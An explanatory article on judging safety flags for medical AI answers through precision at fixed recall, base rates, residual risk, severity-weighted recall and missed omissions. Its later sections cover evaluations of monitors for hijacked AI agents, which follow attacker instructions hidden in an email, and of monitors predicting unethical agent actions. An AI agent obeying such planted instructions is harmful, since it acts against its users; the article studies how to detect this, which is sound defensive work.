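# Precision at a Fixed Recall as a Safety Measure for Flags on Medical AI Output

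## What is a safety flag on medical AI output, and how is it scored?

A safety flag on medical AI output is a warning that software attaches to an answer from a medical AI system when the answer looks likely to harm a patient. Chatbots and clinical assistants produce more answers than clinicians can check, so a hospital or company that wants human review has to choose which answers get it. A second system, the detector, gives every answer a risk score and flags those with high scores for a person to review. Developers often report how well a flag works in a single line, such as "83% precision at 80% recall". Precision is the share of flagged answers that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe answers that the flag catches.

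### From answer to flag

Suppose a patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The medical model replies that he can, as long as he eats first. That answer is dangerous because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. Before the reply goes out, the detector gives it a risk score from 0 to 1, say 0.77, and the system compares the score with a threshold the operator chose in advance. If the threshold is 0.75, the system flags the reply and holds it for a reviewer, perhaps a pharmacist, who can correct it, but if the threshold is 0.80, the reply goes to the patient without a clinician seeing it.

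Pipelines differ in how they handle an answer with a high score. *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* (Mysior, Mysior and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version, which sends flagged answers to human evaluators before they reach the patient. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a design for patient-facing chatbots, releases an answer only if two separate risk scores are both within their thresholds. Otherwise it rewrites the answer and scores it again, and after a set number of failed rounds it hands the case to a fallback or escalation procedure.

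An answer counts as unsafe if it could harm a patient who acted on it, whether through what it says or through what it leaves out. A detector that looks only for false statements will miss unsafe omissions. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of 1,100 consultation cases, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in AI recommendations. The two dentists who labelled answers for Mysior and colleagues counted a missing urgent referral as harmful if the condition might threaten the patient's life.

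A safety flag on medical AI output marks a suspected fault in an AI's answer. It is easy to confuse with the many medical AI systems that flag patients, because both are described in the same terms. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), for example, a language model looked for patients with prescribing problems. A clinician found such problems in 206 of 277 patients, and the model had flagged all 206, a recall of 100%. The condition being detected was a fault in a patient's prescriptions. If a second program had scored the model's medication reviews for errors, that program would have been a detector in the sense used here, and the 100% recall would not measure how well it worked.

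### Where the score comes from

Any program that turns an answer into a number can serve as a detector. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, built one that uses the model's internal values instead of its text. They put questions from medical exams and biomedical research to four small open models, three of them trained on medical material, and used about 21,000 answers from each, all labelled as correct or hallucinated. The detector takes the value of each artificial neuron just after the model has processed a question, multiplies these values by weights learned from labelled answers, and adds up the results. It then converts the sum into a risk score, which is a probability that the answer is a hallucination.

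It shows clearly what a detector computes, but it is a weaker example of a detector for harm because the labels record only whether an answer to a test question was right. Naming the wrong enzyme counts the same as giving the wrong morphine dose, and nobody marked an answer down for omitting a warning.

Other detectors work from the text alone. Mysior and colleagues convert each question and answer into a list of 1,024 numbers and pass the list to a standard classifier, which they trained on 1,680 answers that the dentists had labeled. Another common method is to ask a second language model to judge the answer.

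### The four outcomes

Once a threshold is in place, every answer falls into one of four cells.

| | Unsafe answer | Safe answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Flagged** | caught: true positive (TP) | false alarm: false positive (FP) |
| **Not flagged** | missed: false negative (FN) | passed: true negative (TN) |

All the basic measures are ratios of these cells. Machine-learning researchers and clinicians use different names for most of them.

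| Measure | What it is | Formula | Medical name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | share of flagged answers that are unsafe | TP / (TP + FP) | positive predictive value |
| Recall | share of unsafe answers that the system flags | TP / (TP + FN) | sensitivity |
| False-positive rate | share of safe answers that the system flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 1 − specificity |
| Base rate | share of all answers that are unsafe | (TP + FN) / all | prevalence |
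| Residual risk | share of unflagged answers that are unsafe | FN / (FN + TN) | 1 − negative predictive value |

Recall and the false-positive rate each divide by a column total in the first table, so they describe how the detector treats answers of a known kind. Precision and residual risk each divide by a row total, which mixes the two kinds of answer, so they change with the base rate even when the detector stays the same. The review load is the top row's share of all answers, which is the share that the flag sends to people for review.

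Precision is much easier to observe than recall because reviewers already read the flagged answers, and their decisions give the precision. Measuring recall also requires searching the unflagged answers for unsafe ones. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used a language model to rate the safety of 15,555 health conversations that ChatGPT users had donated. As a check, one of the two authors read a sample and could tie all 128 conversations with a high-risk rating to a concrete failure. This is good evidence about precision, though the reader was not a blinded clinician. The paper notes that the check provides no evidence about risky conversations that the model rated safe.

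Published precision and recall figures do not always refer to the unsafe answers. Lopez-Martinez and Bafna (2024), in *Detecting sensitive medical responses in general purpose large language models*, trained a classifier to sort a chatbot's medical answers into four types. They were most worried about answers that gave advice without sending the user to a professional, which they call sensitive but do not claim are harmful. Their best classifier averaged 77% precision and 69% recall over the four types, but had only 48% precision and 26% recall on sensitive answers. The average is higher mostly because the classifier did well on answers that did not need to be flagged.

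Precision and recall can also describe the content of a single answer. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) use the terms this way in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, where a precision error is a claim that the patient's record does not support and a recall error is a fact from the record that the answer omits. When a flag is scored, an answer is unsafe if either kind of error in it could lead to harm, and recall measures how many of the unsafe answers the flag catches.

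### Moving the threshold

An example with twelve answers shows what the threshold does. In this example, five answers are unsafe, with risk scores of 0.96, 0.91, 0.77, 0.63 and 0.33. The other seven are safe and score 0.84, 0.70, 0.52, 0.41, 0.21, 0.18 and 0.07. The detector is decent but imperfect, since one safe answer scores 0.84, above the warfarin reply at 0.77, and one unsafe answer scores only 0.33.

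| Threshold | Flagged | Unsafe among them | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Residual risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 40% | 14% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 60% | 14% | 25% |
| 0.60 | 6 | 4 | 67% | 80% | 29% | 17% |
| 0.30 | 9 | 5 | 56% | 100% | 57% | 0% |

Each row is one operating point of the same detector. Recall can only rise or stay level as you go down the table, because lowering the threshold never removes a flag. Precision usually falls, because the newly flagged answers have lower scores and more of them are safe. But it can also rise, as it does between 0.80 and 0.75, where the only newly flagged answer is the warfarin reply, which is unsafe.

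The same pattern appears in the hallucination detector of Vankadaru and colleagues, who report precision at four levels of recall. For Llama-3.1, the only general-purpose model among their four, precision drops from 58% at 50% recall to 41% at 90% recall. For Meditron, one of the medical models, it drops only from 76% to 74%.

A detector's precision can be measured only after someone chooses a threshold, and people often choose it without much thought. *CARE* (2026), a paper on AI summaries of medical documents, reports that operators often run off-the-shelf detectors at a default threshold of 0.5, where some flag too little and others too much.

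### Why recall comes first

Results from *Don't Be My Doctor!* (Cheng, Gentile and colleagues, 2024) show why precision should be compared at the same level of recall. The paper tested how well several language models recognised health advice, harmful or otherwise, in 402 sentences, of which 241 contained advice. A fine-tuned model called RoBERTa-Large reached 89% precision and 59% recall, raising 17 false alarms and missing 99 pieces of advice. GPT-4o reached 80% precision and 93% recall, raising 58 false alarms and missing 16 pieces of advice. Because their recall differs, the precision figures don't show whether RoBERTa-Large is the worse detector or a better one with too strict a cut-off.

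Precision without a stated recall is also easy to inflate. In the example of the dozen answers, a threshold of 0.90 gives perfect precision but lets through three of the five unsafe answers. Recall alone has the same problem, since a system that flags everything has 100% recall but saves the reviewers no work.

Developers therefore hold one of the two still, and in a safety setting they have a good reason to hold recall. A false alarm costs a reviewer some minutes. A miss reaches the patient, and usually nobody finds out. Mysior and colleagues take this view openly. On 420 test answers their classifier raised 122 false alarms and missed 28 harmful answers, and they call that the preferable direction of error, while granting that too many false alarms wear reviewers down. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) has a more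 lopsided case. A language model acting as judge caught nearly all the clinical answers that physicians considered unsafe, but it flagged about four safe answers for each one it caught, which is a precision of roughly 20%. (The estimate rests on six to eight unsafe answers, so it is rough.)

Fixing recall also makes the comparison simple. Run two detectors on the same answers at 80% recall and both catch the same number of unsafe ones. The only thing left to differ is the number of false alarms, which follows directly from precision:

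false alarms = unsafe answers caught × (1 − precision) / precision

At 75% precision, a reviewer reads about 33 safe answers for every 100 unsafe ones caught. At 47%, the number is about 113. Vankadaru and colleagues report precisions close to these at 80% recall, the higher one for Meditron and the lower one for Llama-3.1. The lower precision doesn't show that the Llama-3.1 detector is worse, because the two detectors worked on different answers. Meditron hallucinated in 56% of its answers and Llama-3.1 in only 21%, so the Llama-3.1 detector had far fewer bad answers to find. It had the best ROC-AUC, a measure that covers all thresholds, of the four detectors.

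Precision has to be compared with some other quantity held fixed, and a minimum recall is the natural choice when the concern is harm to patients. The right minimum may not be 80%, however, and a clinic with two reviewers might sensibly fix the review load instead and ask which detector catches the most within it.

### A stream of 10,000 answers

Percentages don't show how many patients are involved, so it helps to apply them to a fixed number of answers. In this example, a medical AI gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are unsafe and 9,500 are safe, so the base rate of unsafe answers is 5%.

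That 5% is an assumption, and measured rates vary. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots on 222 patient questions and found between 5% and 13% of responses unsafe, according to the summary in *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026). *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* covered a painful nerve complication of diabetes and found 28 of 300 answers unsafe or potentially unsafe. ChatGPT had the lowest rate, at 5%, and the Chinese chatbot Doubao had the highest, at 15%. The physicians in the study of the lopsided judge found roughly 2% to 7% of answers unsafe in their ordinary samples.

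Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report a much higher figure, with about one in five real health conversations rated high-risk. But they score each conversation by its worst message, so the rate per answer must be lower. Their rater was also a language model, not a clinician. Five per cent is therefore a plausible rate for single answers, towards the lower end of what researchers have found.

Two hypothetical flags will run on this stream, and a developer could advertise both as having 83% precision at 80% recall. Flag A's figures come from real use, where 5% of answers are unsafe, while Flag B's come from a test set where half are.

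## Why can a flag that is right 83% of the time still be unsafe?

Precision describes only the answers a detector flags, so it doesn't measure the harm from answers the detector misses. Flag A shows this in the best case, because both of its figures hold on the stream of 10,000 answers, whereas Flag B's precision would drop sharply there.

Flag A catches 80% of the 500 unsafe answers, which is 400. If 83% of the answers it flags are unsafe, it flags 400 / 0.83, or about 482 answers, and 82 of them are false alarms. The other 9,518 answers go straight to patients, and 100 of them are unsafe and could harm a patient who acted on them. The residual risk is therefore 100 / 9,518, or 1.05% (about one unflagged answer in 95), down from 5% without the flag.

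### The same precision at a different recall

The 83% has almost no influence on that 1.05%. Suppose the flag stays right 83% of the time while its recall changes:

| Recall | Unsafe answers caught | False alarms | Unsafe answers missed | Residual risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 475 | 97 | 25 | 0.3% |
| 80% | 400 | 82 | 100 | 1.05% |
| 50% | 250 | 51 | 250 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 450 | 4.5% |

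A developer could truthfully advertise the flag in every row as having "83% precision", but in the last row patients face nearly the same risk as they would with no flag.

The formula for residual risk shows why:

residual risk = base rate × (1 − recall) / (1 − base rate × recall / precision)

The top of the fraction is the share of all answers that are unsafe and missed, and the bottom is the share that goes unflagged. Precision appears only in the bottom, which stays close to 1 when unsafe answers are rare and precision is reasonably high. If Flag A never raised a false alarm, its residual risk would be 1.04% instead of 1.05%. Reviewers would have 82 fewer answers to check, but the same 100 unsafe answers would reach patients.

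### Severe and mild errors

Most of the safety information in "83% precision at 80% recall" is in the recall figure, but recall gives every unsafe answer equal weight. Failing to mention that a hay fever tablet causes drowsiness counts as much as telling a man with crushing chest pain to lie down.

Suppose 50 of the 500 unsafe answers are severe and 450 are mild. One flag catches 380 mild answers and 20 severe ones, while another catches 350 mild answers and all 50 severe ones. Both catch 400 of the 500, so both have 80% recall. If each also raises 82 false alarms, both have 83% precision, but the first misses 30 severe answers and the second misses none.

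Recall by severity class, which is recall worked out for each class on its own, separates them. The first flag has 84% recall on mild errors and 40% on severe ones, while the second has 78% and 100%. Anyone who wants a single number can use severity-weighted recall:

severity-weighted recall = sum of (weight × answers caught) / sum of (weight × unsafe answers), taken over the classes

If a severe error counts as much as ten mild ones, the first flag scores (380 + 200) / (450 + 500), or 61%, and the second scores 89%. The weight of ten is a judgement about how bad the harms are, and a weight of fifty would lower the first flag's score to 47%. It is better to publish the recall for each class and let readers apply their own weights.

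Recall on severe errors is hard to measure precisely because such errors are rare. If a flag catches 20 out of 50, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54%. Graders also have to agree on what is severe. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, two language models graded the importance of the same details. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models working from a written rubric reached 0.66. Some of that gain may come from the change of models, but severity classes without a written definition are probably unreliable.

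### Which errors get through

The split of 84% and 40% is invented, but automated graders do miss some kinds of error much more than others. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Rubrics Fail* by planting errors. They took 500 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and had OpenAI's o3 model answer them. Another model then made altered copies of the answers, each with one error from a list of 13 types, using each type wherever it fitted the answer. This gave 1,921 pairs of original and altered answers. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked a sample of such pairs, and in 80% of their ratings they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

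GPT-4.1 graded the answers in two ways. In the first test, it used HealthBench's criteria, and a planted error counted as detected if the original answer scored higher than the altered one. In the second, it used a list with one general criterion for each type of error, and the test measured how often it marked the matching criterion as met. The second test is closer to a detector's job because nobody writes grading criteria for a patient's question before the chatbot answers it.

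| Planted error | Caught by the matching general criterion | Original scored higher under HealthBench's criteria | Reviewers' ratings that it could change care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated evidence | 90.6% | 18.8% | 50% |
| Over-triage (urging needless urgent care) | 86.4% | 46.6% | 72% |
| Treatment error | 61.8% | 60.5% | 94% |
| Missed contraindication | 56.8% | 56.7% | 94% |
| Under-triage (advising a patient to wait who needs care) | 43.6% | 72.8% | 100% |
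| Dosage error | 30.8% | 19.9% | 100% |
| Threshold error (a wrong cut-off, such as a blood pressure target) | 16.7% | 15.8% | 100% |
| Omission | 2.2% | 33.6% | 94% |

With the general criteria, GPT-4.1 caught most of the over-triage cases, where the answer sent a patient to the emergency department needlessly, but fewer than half of the under-triage cases, where the answer wrongly told a patient to wait. The under-triage cases are more dangerous to miss. At those rates, it would catch 389 of 450 over-triage cases and 22 of 50 under-triage cases, for an overall recall of 82%, which is close to that of the invented flag.

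Under HealthBench's criteria the order reverses, and under-triage becomes the easiest error to detect, because what a grader catches depends heavily on what it is told to look for. A physician who writes criteria for a question about chest pain can see in advance that urgency matters, so a criterion about it usually exists. Few physicians would think to include the exact cut-off that an answer might get wrong. No relevant question-specific criterion existed for 88% of the threshold errors, compared with 24% of the under-triage errors.

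The first column understates what a flag would catch, because a flag doesn't have to name the error correctly and 68% of the answers with a missed contraindication also met a criterion for some other error. The high figure for fabricated evidence is suspect because when Farrow and colleagues swapped in 30 real studies published after 2024, GPT-4.1 called 29 of them fabricated. The errors were also planted, one per answer, and the reviewers' ratings are based on nine pairs per type. The mismatch between detection and seriousness doesn't hold for every type, since GPT-4.1 also missed nearly all the overgeneralised claims, which the reviewers took less seriously.

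### Why omissions are harder to flag

A false statement gives the detector something to check. If an answer recommends aspirin for a child with an ear infection, the detector can check whether aspirin is safe for children. If the answer fails to say that a stiff neck and fever need urgent care, no sentence in it is wrong, so the detector has to identify the warning that should be there before it can flag the omission.

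Fox and colleagues measured the difference on 500 pairs of notes from medical consultations. Each pair had a clean note and a copy with one flaw, which was a missing fact in 298 pairs and added or altered content in 202. Language models acting as judges read the consultation transcript and scored each note. Across eight judge designs, the probability of scoring the flawed note below the clean one was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where 0.50 is chance. In use, there is no clean version to compare with. On single notes, the best of the scored designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a gap too small to distinguish from noise. The judge that the firm behind the study runs in production did no better on omissions.

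Rewording the prompt and taking votes over repeated runs didn't fix this. Having the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help. One version caught 37% of the notes with omissions and flagged 6% of the clean ones. Checking for specific facts probably also explains the bottom row of the table above. A general instruction to look for missing steps caught 2.2% of omissions, but HealthBench's criteria, which often name the particular fact an answer should contain, registered 33.6%.

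Chatbot answers are harder to check than clinical notes. A judge can use the transcript to determine what belongs in a note, but a detector has no comparable reference for an answer to a patient, so it must first determine what a good answer would include.

This matters because omissions are common. In *First, do NOHARM*, they made up most of the errors overall, not only most of the severe ones. *IatroBench* (2026) cites a share of 76.6% for a version with 100 cases and 31 models. Suppose that 400 of the 500 unsafe answers are unsafe because of what they leave out. A detector that caught every false statement and 37% of the omissions would have a recall of about 50%. If the test set's labellers had looked only for false statements, the same detector would appear to have a recall of 100%.

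### Accuracy and confidence as substitutes

Labels for harm are expensive, and using accuracy in their place assumes that a system with fewer wrong answers is safer. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, using 200 multiple-choice questions in radiology. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. Thirty-four models answered the questions under six conditions, two of which supplied reference material from the website Radiopaedia. One of these used a single search, and the other used an "agentic" system that searched and reasoned in several steps.

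Moving from the single search to the agentic system raised average accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1%, but high-risk errors also rose, from 9.6% to 10.3% of questions. Confident harmful errors rose more, from 5.7% to 8.0%. The share of wrong answers that were high-risk went from 40% to 47%.

This is little more than a counterexample to the assumption. A rise of 0.7 points is between one and two questions out of 200, and elsewhere in the study accuracy and safety improved together. When the models received a short explanation by a clinician who knew the right answer, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1% and high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. Accuracy is a rough guide to safety, and it can rank two systems in the wrong order when they are close.

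The study's confidence results bear more directly on flags, because some detectors use a model's own uncertainty as the risk score. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by asking each question repeatedly and checking how consistently the model chose the same option. Without reference material, average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers, 86.8% on wrong answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. With the agentic system, the figures were 96.8%, 90.6% and 93.0%. In both cases, confidence was slightly higher on high-risk errors than on wrong answers overall, so a flag based on this kind of confidence would tend to have lower recall on them.

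### Is any reduction in risk a gain?

A defender of Flag A can reply that the flag removes harm and adds none. If reviewers correct every answer they receive, the flag cuts the number of unsafe answers that reach patients from 500 to 100. Even the flag with 40% recall on severe errors stops 20 of them.

A flag that removes some unsafe answers reduces harm as long as users trust the unflagged answers no more than they did before. But a user who knows that a safety system screens the answers may stop checking with a pharmacist, and harm depends on how often people act on unsafe answers as well as how many they receive. The flag increases harm if the chance of acting on an unsafe answer grows by a factor of more than 1 / (1 − recall). That factor is 5 for Flag A but only 1.11 for a flag with 10% recall, so a modest rise in trust would cancel the second flag's benefit. For severe errors at 40%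 recall, the factor is 1.67. If patients used to act on 30% of such answers and now act on more than half, the flag has increased severe harm, even though it removes 40% of the severe errors.

The gain may also be very uneven. In the radiology study, dangerous errors were concentrated in a few questions. Without reference material, more than half of the 34 models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions, and 33 made one on the worst question. A detector built on a similar model could easily miss the same errors. Suppose all of Flag A's 100 misses concern one complaint, which accounts for 500 of the 10,000 answers, and the detector flags none of those 500. Patients with that complaint face a 20% risk of an unsafe answer with or without the flag, and any extra trust the flag creates leaves them worse off.

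## How does the share of unsafe answers change what a flag is worth?

On the stream of 10,000 answers, Flag B catches 400 of the 500 unsafe ones and raises 1,577 false alarms, so its precision is 20%. Its developer correctly measured 83% on the test set. The detector and threshold are the same in both cases, but 50% of the answers in the test set are unsafe, compared with 5% in the stream.

### The precision formula

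Precision depends on the base rate (π), the recall (r) and the false-positive rate (f). In any batch of answers, a share π is unsafe and the flag catches r of those, so correct flags make up πr of the batch. The other 1 − π are safe and the flag marks f of those by mistake, so false alarms make up (1 − π)f. The precision is then:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

For Flag B on the stream, πr is 0.05 × 0.80, or 0.040, and (1 − π)f is 0.95 × 0.166, or 0.158. Dividing 0.040 by their sum, 0.198, gives a precision of 20%.

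The formula is Bayes' theorem applied to flags. Using it to extend a test-set result to real use assumes that r and f stay the same when the base rate changes. That is reasonable if real use involves the same kinds of safe and unsafe answers as the test set, only in different proportions.

The formula also works backwards. Anyone who knows a flag's precision (p), its recall and the base rate of the test set can recover the false-positive rate:

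f = r × π/(1 − π) × (1 − p)/p

When half the test set is unsafe, π/(1 − π) is 1, and 83% precision at 80% recall gives a false-positive rate of 16.4%. The false-positive rate used for Flag B, 16.6%, corresponds to a precision of 82.8%, which rounds to 83%, and to an ROC-AUC of about 0.90 under assumptions explained in the next section. Flag A has 83% precision when only 5% of answers are unsafe, so the same calculation gives a false-positive rate of 0.86%. Flag B therefore stops safe answers about 19 times as often as Flag A, although a developer could report 83% precision at 80% recall for both.

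The calculation is easier to do in one's head with odds, meaning the number of unsafe answers for each safe one:

odds among flagged answers = odds among all answers × r/f

The likelihood ratio, r/f, is how many times more likely the flag is to mark an unsafe answer than a safe one. It is 4.8 for Flag B and 93 for Flag A. At a 5% base rate, the odds that an answer is unsafe are 1 to 19 before any flag is applied. Multiplying by Flag B's ratio of 4.8 raises them to about 1 to 4, so about one in five of its flags is correct. On a test set that is half unsafe, the starting odds are 1 to 1, and 83% of Flag B's flags are correct.

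### Flag B at different base rates

This is what Flag B does to 10,000 answers as unsafe ones become rarer:

| Base rate | Unsafe answers caught | False alarms | Precision | Residual risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4,000 | 830 | 83% | 19% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 1,328 | 55% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 800 | 1,494 | 35% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 400 | 1,577 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 80 | 1,643 | 4.6% | 0.24% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,658 | 0.5% | 0.02% |

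Once the share of unsafe answers falls below 10%, the number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly every answer is safe and the flag stops about one safe answer in six. Reviewers therefore still have to read at least roughly 1,600 answers, even as they find fewer unsafe ones. At 5% they read about five answers for each unsafe one they find, and at 1% more than 21.

Flag B still helps reviewers find unsafe answers when the base rate is 1%. They would have to read 100 randomly chosen answers, on average, to find an unsafe one, but only about 21 flagged answers. The flag therefore makes their reading 4.6 times as productive, compared with 4 times at a 5% base rate and 1.7 times at 50%. This advantage over random checking rises towards r/f, which is 4.8, as unsafe answers become rarer. Whether one find in 21 is worth a pharmacist's time depends on the harm at stake as well as the precision.

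Precision can fall because the medical model has improved. If the company replaces its model with one that gives unsafe answers 2.5% of the time instead of 5%, Flag B misses 50 unsafe answers instead of 100. But its precision also drops from 20% to 11%, and reviewers will probably complain that the detector has got worse.

### How much better would the detector have to be?

Pretrial courts in the United States have the same problem when they use scoring tools to mark defendants as likely to commit violence if released, because violent re-arrest is rare. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) calculates that at a base rate of 3%, r/f must be at least 32 for such a mark to be right at least half the time. Published evidence suggests that current tools reach between 2 and 6, a range that includes Flag B's 4.8.

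The second column below gives the ratios Pollanen lists for 50% precision. The other two columns apply the same formula to the advertised 83%.

| Base rate | r/f needed for 50% precision | r/f needed for 83% precision | Highest false-positive rate that allows 83% precision at 80% recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 44 | 1.8% |
| 5% | 19 | 93 | 0.86% |
| 2% | 49 | 239 | 0.33% |
| 1% | 99 | 483 | 0.17% |

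Flag B would keep its advertised precision at a 1% base rate only if its false-positive rate fell to about a hundredth of its current value with no loss of recall.

Developers sometimes respond to poor precision by recalibrating the detector, which means rescaling its risk scores so that, for example, 30% of answers scored 0.3 are unsafe. This makes the scores better estimates of risk but doesn't improve the flag. Pollanen proves that if the rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, every old threshold has a new one that flags exactly the same answers, so r and f don't change. With recall fixed at 80%, raising precision on the same stream requires a detector that ranks the answers better.

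### Why test sets are often half unsafe

Testing a detector on a set where half the answers are unsafe is usually sensible, even if real streams contain few unsafe answers. Only unsafe answers give information about recall, and at a 5% base rate clinicians would have to label 10,000 answers to find 500 of them. A set with 500 unsafe and 500 safe answers needs a tenth of the labelling, provided the developer has some way to obtain the unsafe ones.

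Many developers create unsafe examples by planting an error in a good answer, as in the tests of altered HealthBench answers and flawed clinical notes, so each unsafe example is paired with a safe one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test for programs that monitor AI agents, also uses pairs, so that a monitor can't score well just by learning which tasks tend to go wrong. It has 1,000 descriptions of an agent working through a task step by step. Half lead up to something unethical, and each of these is paired with an ethical sequence for the same task. The monitor has to predict from the harmless-looking early steps which sequences will become unethical.

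The share of unsafe answers in a test set doesn't distort recall or the false-positive rate, but it does distort measures that mix safe and unsafe answers, such as precision, accuracy and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). On a half-unsafe set, a program that flags everything has 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.667. One small language model in *PreAct-Bench* scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, which is no better than flagging everything.

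Balanced test sets also make large differences between flags look small. Flag A would reach 99% precision on the test set and Flag B would reach 83%, but that 16-point gap grows to 63 points on the stream.

Researchers in other fields do the same. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormally behaving AI agents. A hijacked agent has started following an attacker's instructions, perhaps hidden in an email it read. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal cases, 16% to 86% of the cases were abnormal. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share to test its effect.

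Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured what happens when someone does carry a precision figure from one setting to another. Their detector has nothing to do with medicine or language models. It scans share-index futures for sudden price jumps and treats each jump as an economic announcement, and official calendars then show which detections were real. The same detector ran on three sets of dates:

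| Dates searched | Base rate | Detections | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 126 | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (US jobs reports) | 82% | 122 | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month (inflation figures) | 10.5% | 596 | 18% |

Someone who had tested the detector on the first two sets and averaged the results would have expected 95.5% precision on the third. The formula predicted 17.7%, and the measured precision was 18.3%. The prediction was helped by the fact that Huang and colleagues used the recall measured on each set of dates, which differed between sets. The main problem with averaging, more than the differences in recall, was that the Federal Reserve dates included no safe cases, so a detector would have had perfect precision on them whatever its false-positive rate, f. A developer can learn almost nothing about f from a test set with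 very few safe cases, and f matters most when unsafe cases are rare.

Even a decent number of safe cases may be too few. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions. That result is still compatible with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, so at a 2% base rate they could guarantee a precision of only 77%. (The detector had mostly learned the stock phrases of the program that generated the data, and on a second benchmark it flagged nothing.)

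### The mix of safe answers

The formula treats f as one number, but some safe answers are much easier to mistake for unsafe ones. A detector will rarely flag "Drink plenty of fluids," but it will probably flag a correct answer that tells a cancer patient to take a morphine dose that would be dangerous for most people.

Abbasi and colleagues measured this by training a fairly simple detector based on which tools an agent had used and how it had behaved. They set the threshold to catch 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data. On new sessions, the detector caught 77% of the hijacked ones, and its ROC-AUC was 0.879, which many papers would present as good. It also flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that resemble harmful ones.

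They then used the formula to work out the precision if 2% of sessions were hijacked:

| Harmless sessions in the mix | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 27% hard negatives (the test set as it stood) | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

So the detector with an ROC-AUC of 0.879 would raise about 12 false alarms for each hijacked session it found, and choosing different harmless sessions could by itself change its precision by a factor of three. The 2% hijacking rate is an assumption, since nobody knows how often agents are hijacked. Most of the data were also synthetic, but the same arithmetic would apply to medical answers.

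A stronger detector had the same problem. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a published set of instructions that has a language model judge whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 3.8% of the harmless sessions in one benchmark and 31% in another, while catching 87% to 88% of the hijacked sessions in both. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 32% with the first benchmark's harmless sessions and 5% with the second's, so quoting either figure alone would give a badly incomplete picture.

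Suppose Flag B's detector flags 10% of plain safe answers and 43% of borderline ones, and a fifth of the safe answers in the test set were borderline, which gives the overall false-positive rate of 16.6%. If a general wellness service gets almost no borderline answers, its false-positive rate will be 10%, and at a 5% base rate its precision will be 30%. In a cancer clinic with the same detector, threshold and base rate, but where half of the safe answers are borderline, the false-positive rate will be 26.5% and the precision 14%.

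A test set can make a flag look better or worse than it is, and it isn't obvious in advance which will happen. Safe answers picked at random from easy questions will make the flag look better. Safe answers that closely match unsafe ones are probably harder to classify than the average answer in a real stream, so they may make it look worse. A developer can avoid both errors by taking the safe half of the test set from real use, and safe answers are at least easy to collect.

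### Reporting precision at a stated base rate

A simple fix is to keep the balanced test set but report the precision the detector would have at a realistic base rate. *PreAct-Bench* calls this Precision@π and sets π at 8%, roughly the share of user requests that were malicious in two earlier studies. The paper describes this figure as only a stand-in, because malicious user requests differ from misbehaviour by an agent.

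Switching from F1 on a balanced set to precision at a base rate of 8% reverses the order of two leading models. Google's Gemma3-27B had a higher F1 score than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 0.839 against 0.815, but its precision at the 8% base rate is 35%, while GPT-5.4's is 100%. By the formula, 35% at that base rate corresponds to about 86% on a half-unsafe set, so the weakness was easy to overlook. GPT-5.4 misses more of the unethical sequences, 31% compared with 14% for Gemma3-27B. The paper set a standard it calls lenient, at least 70% precision with no more than 25% of unethical sequences missed, and no model it tested met both conditions.

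GPT-5.4's perfect score means that it raised no false alarms in this test, but a larger test might have turned up a few. Setting the rate of misbehaviour at 8% also favours some detectors over others. If the real rate were 1%, even a few false alarms would matter much more.

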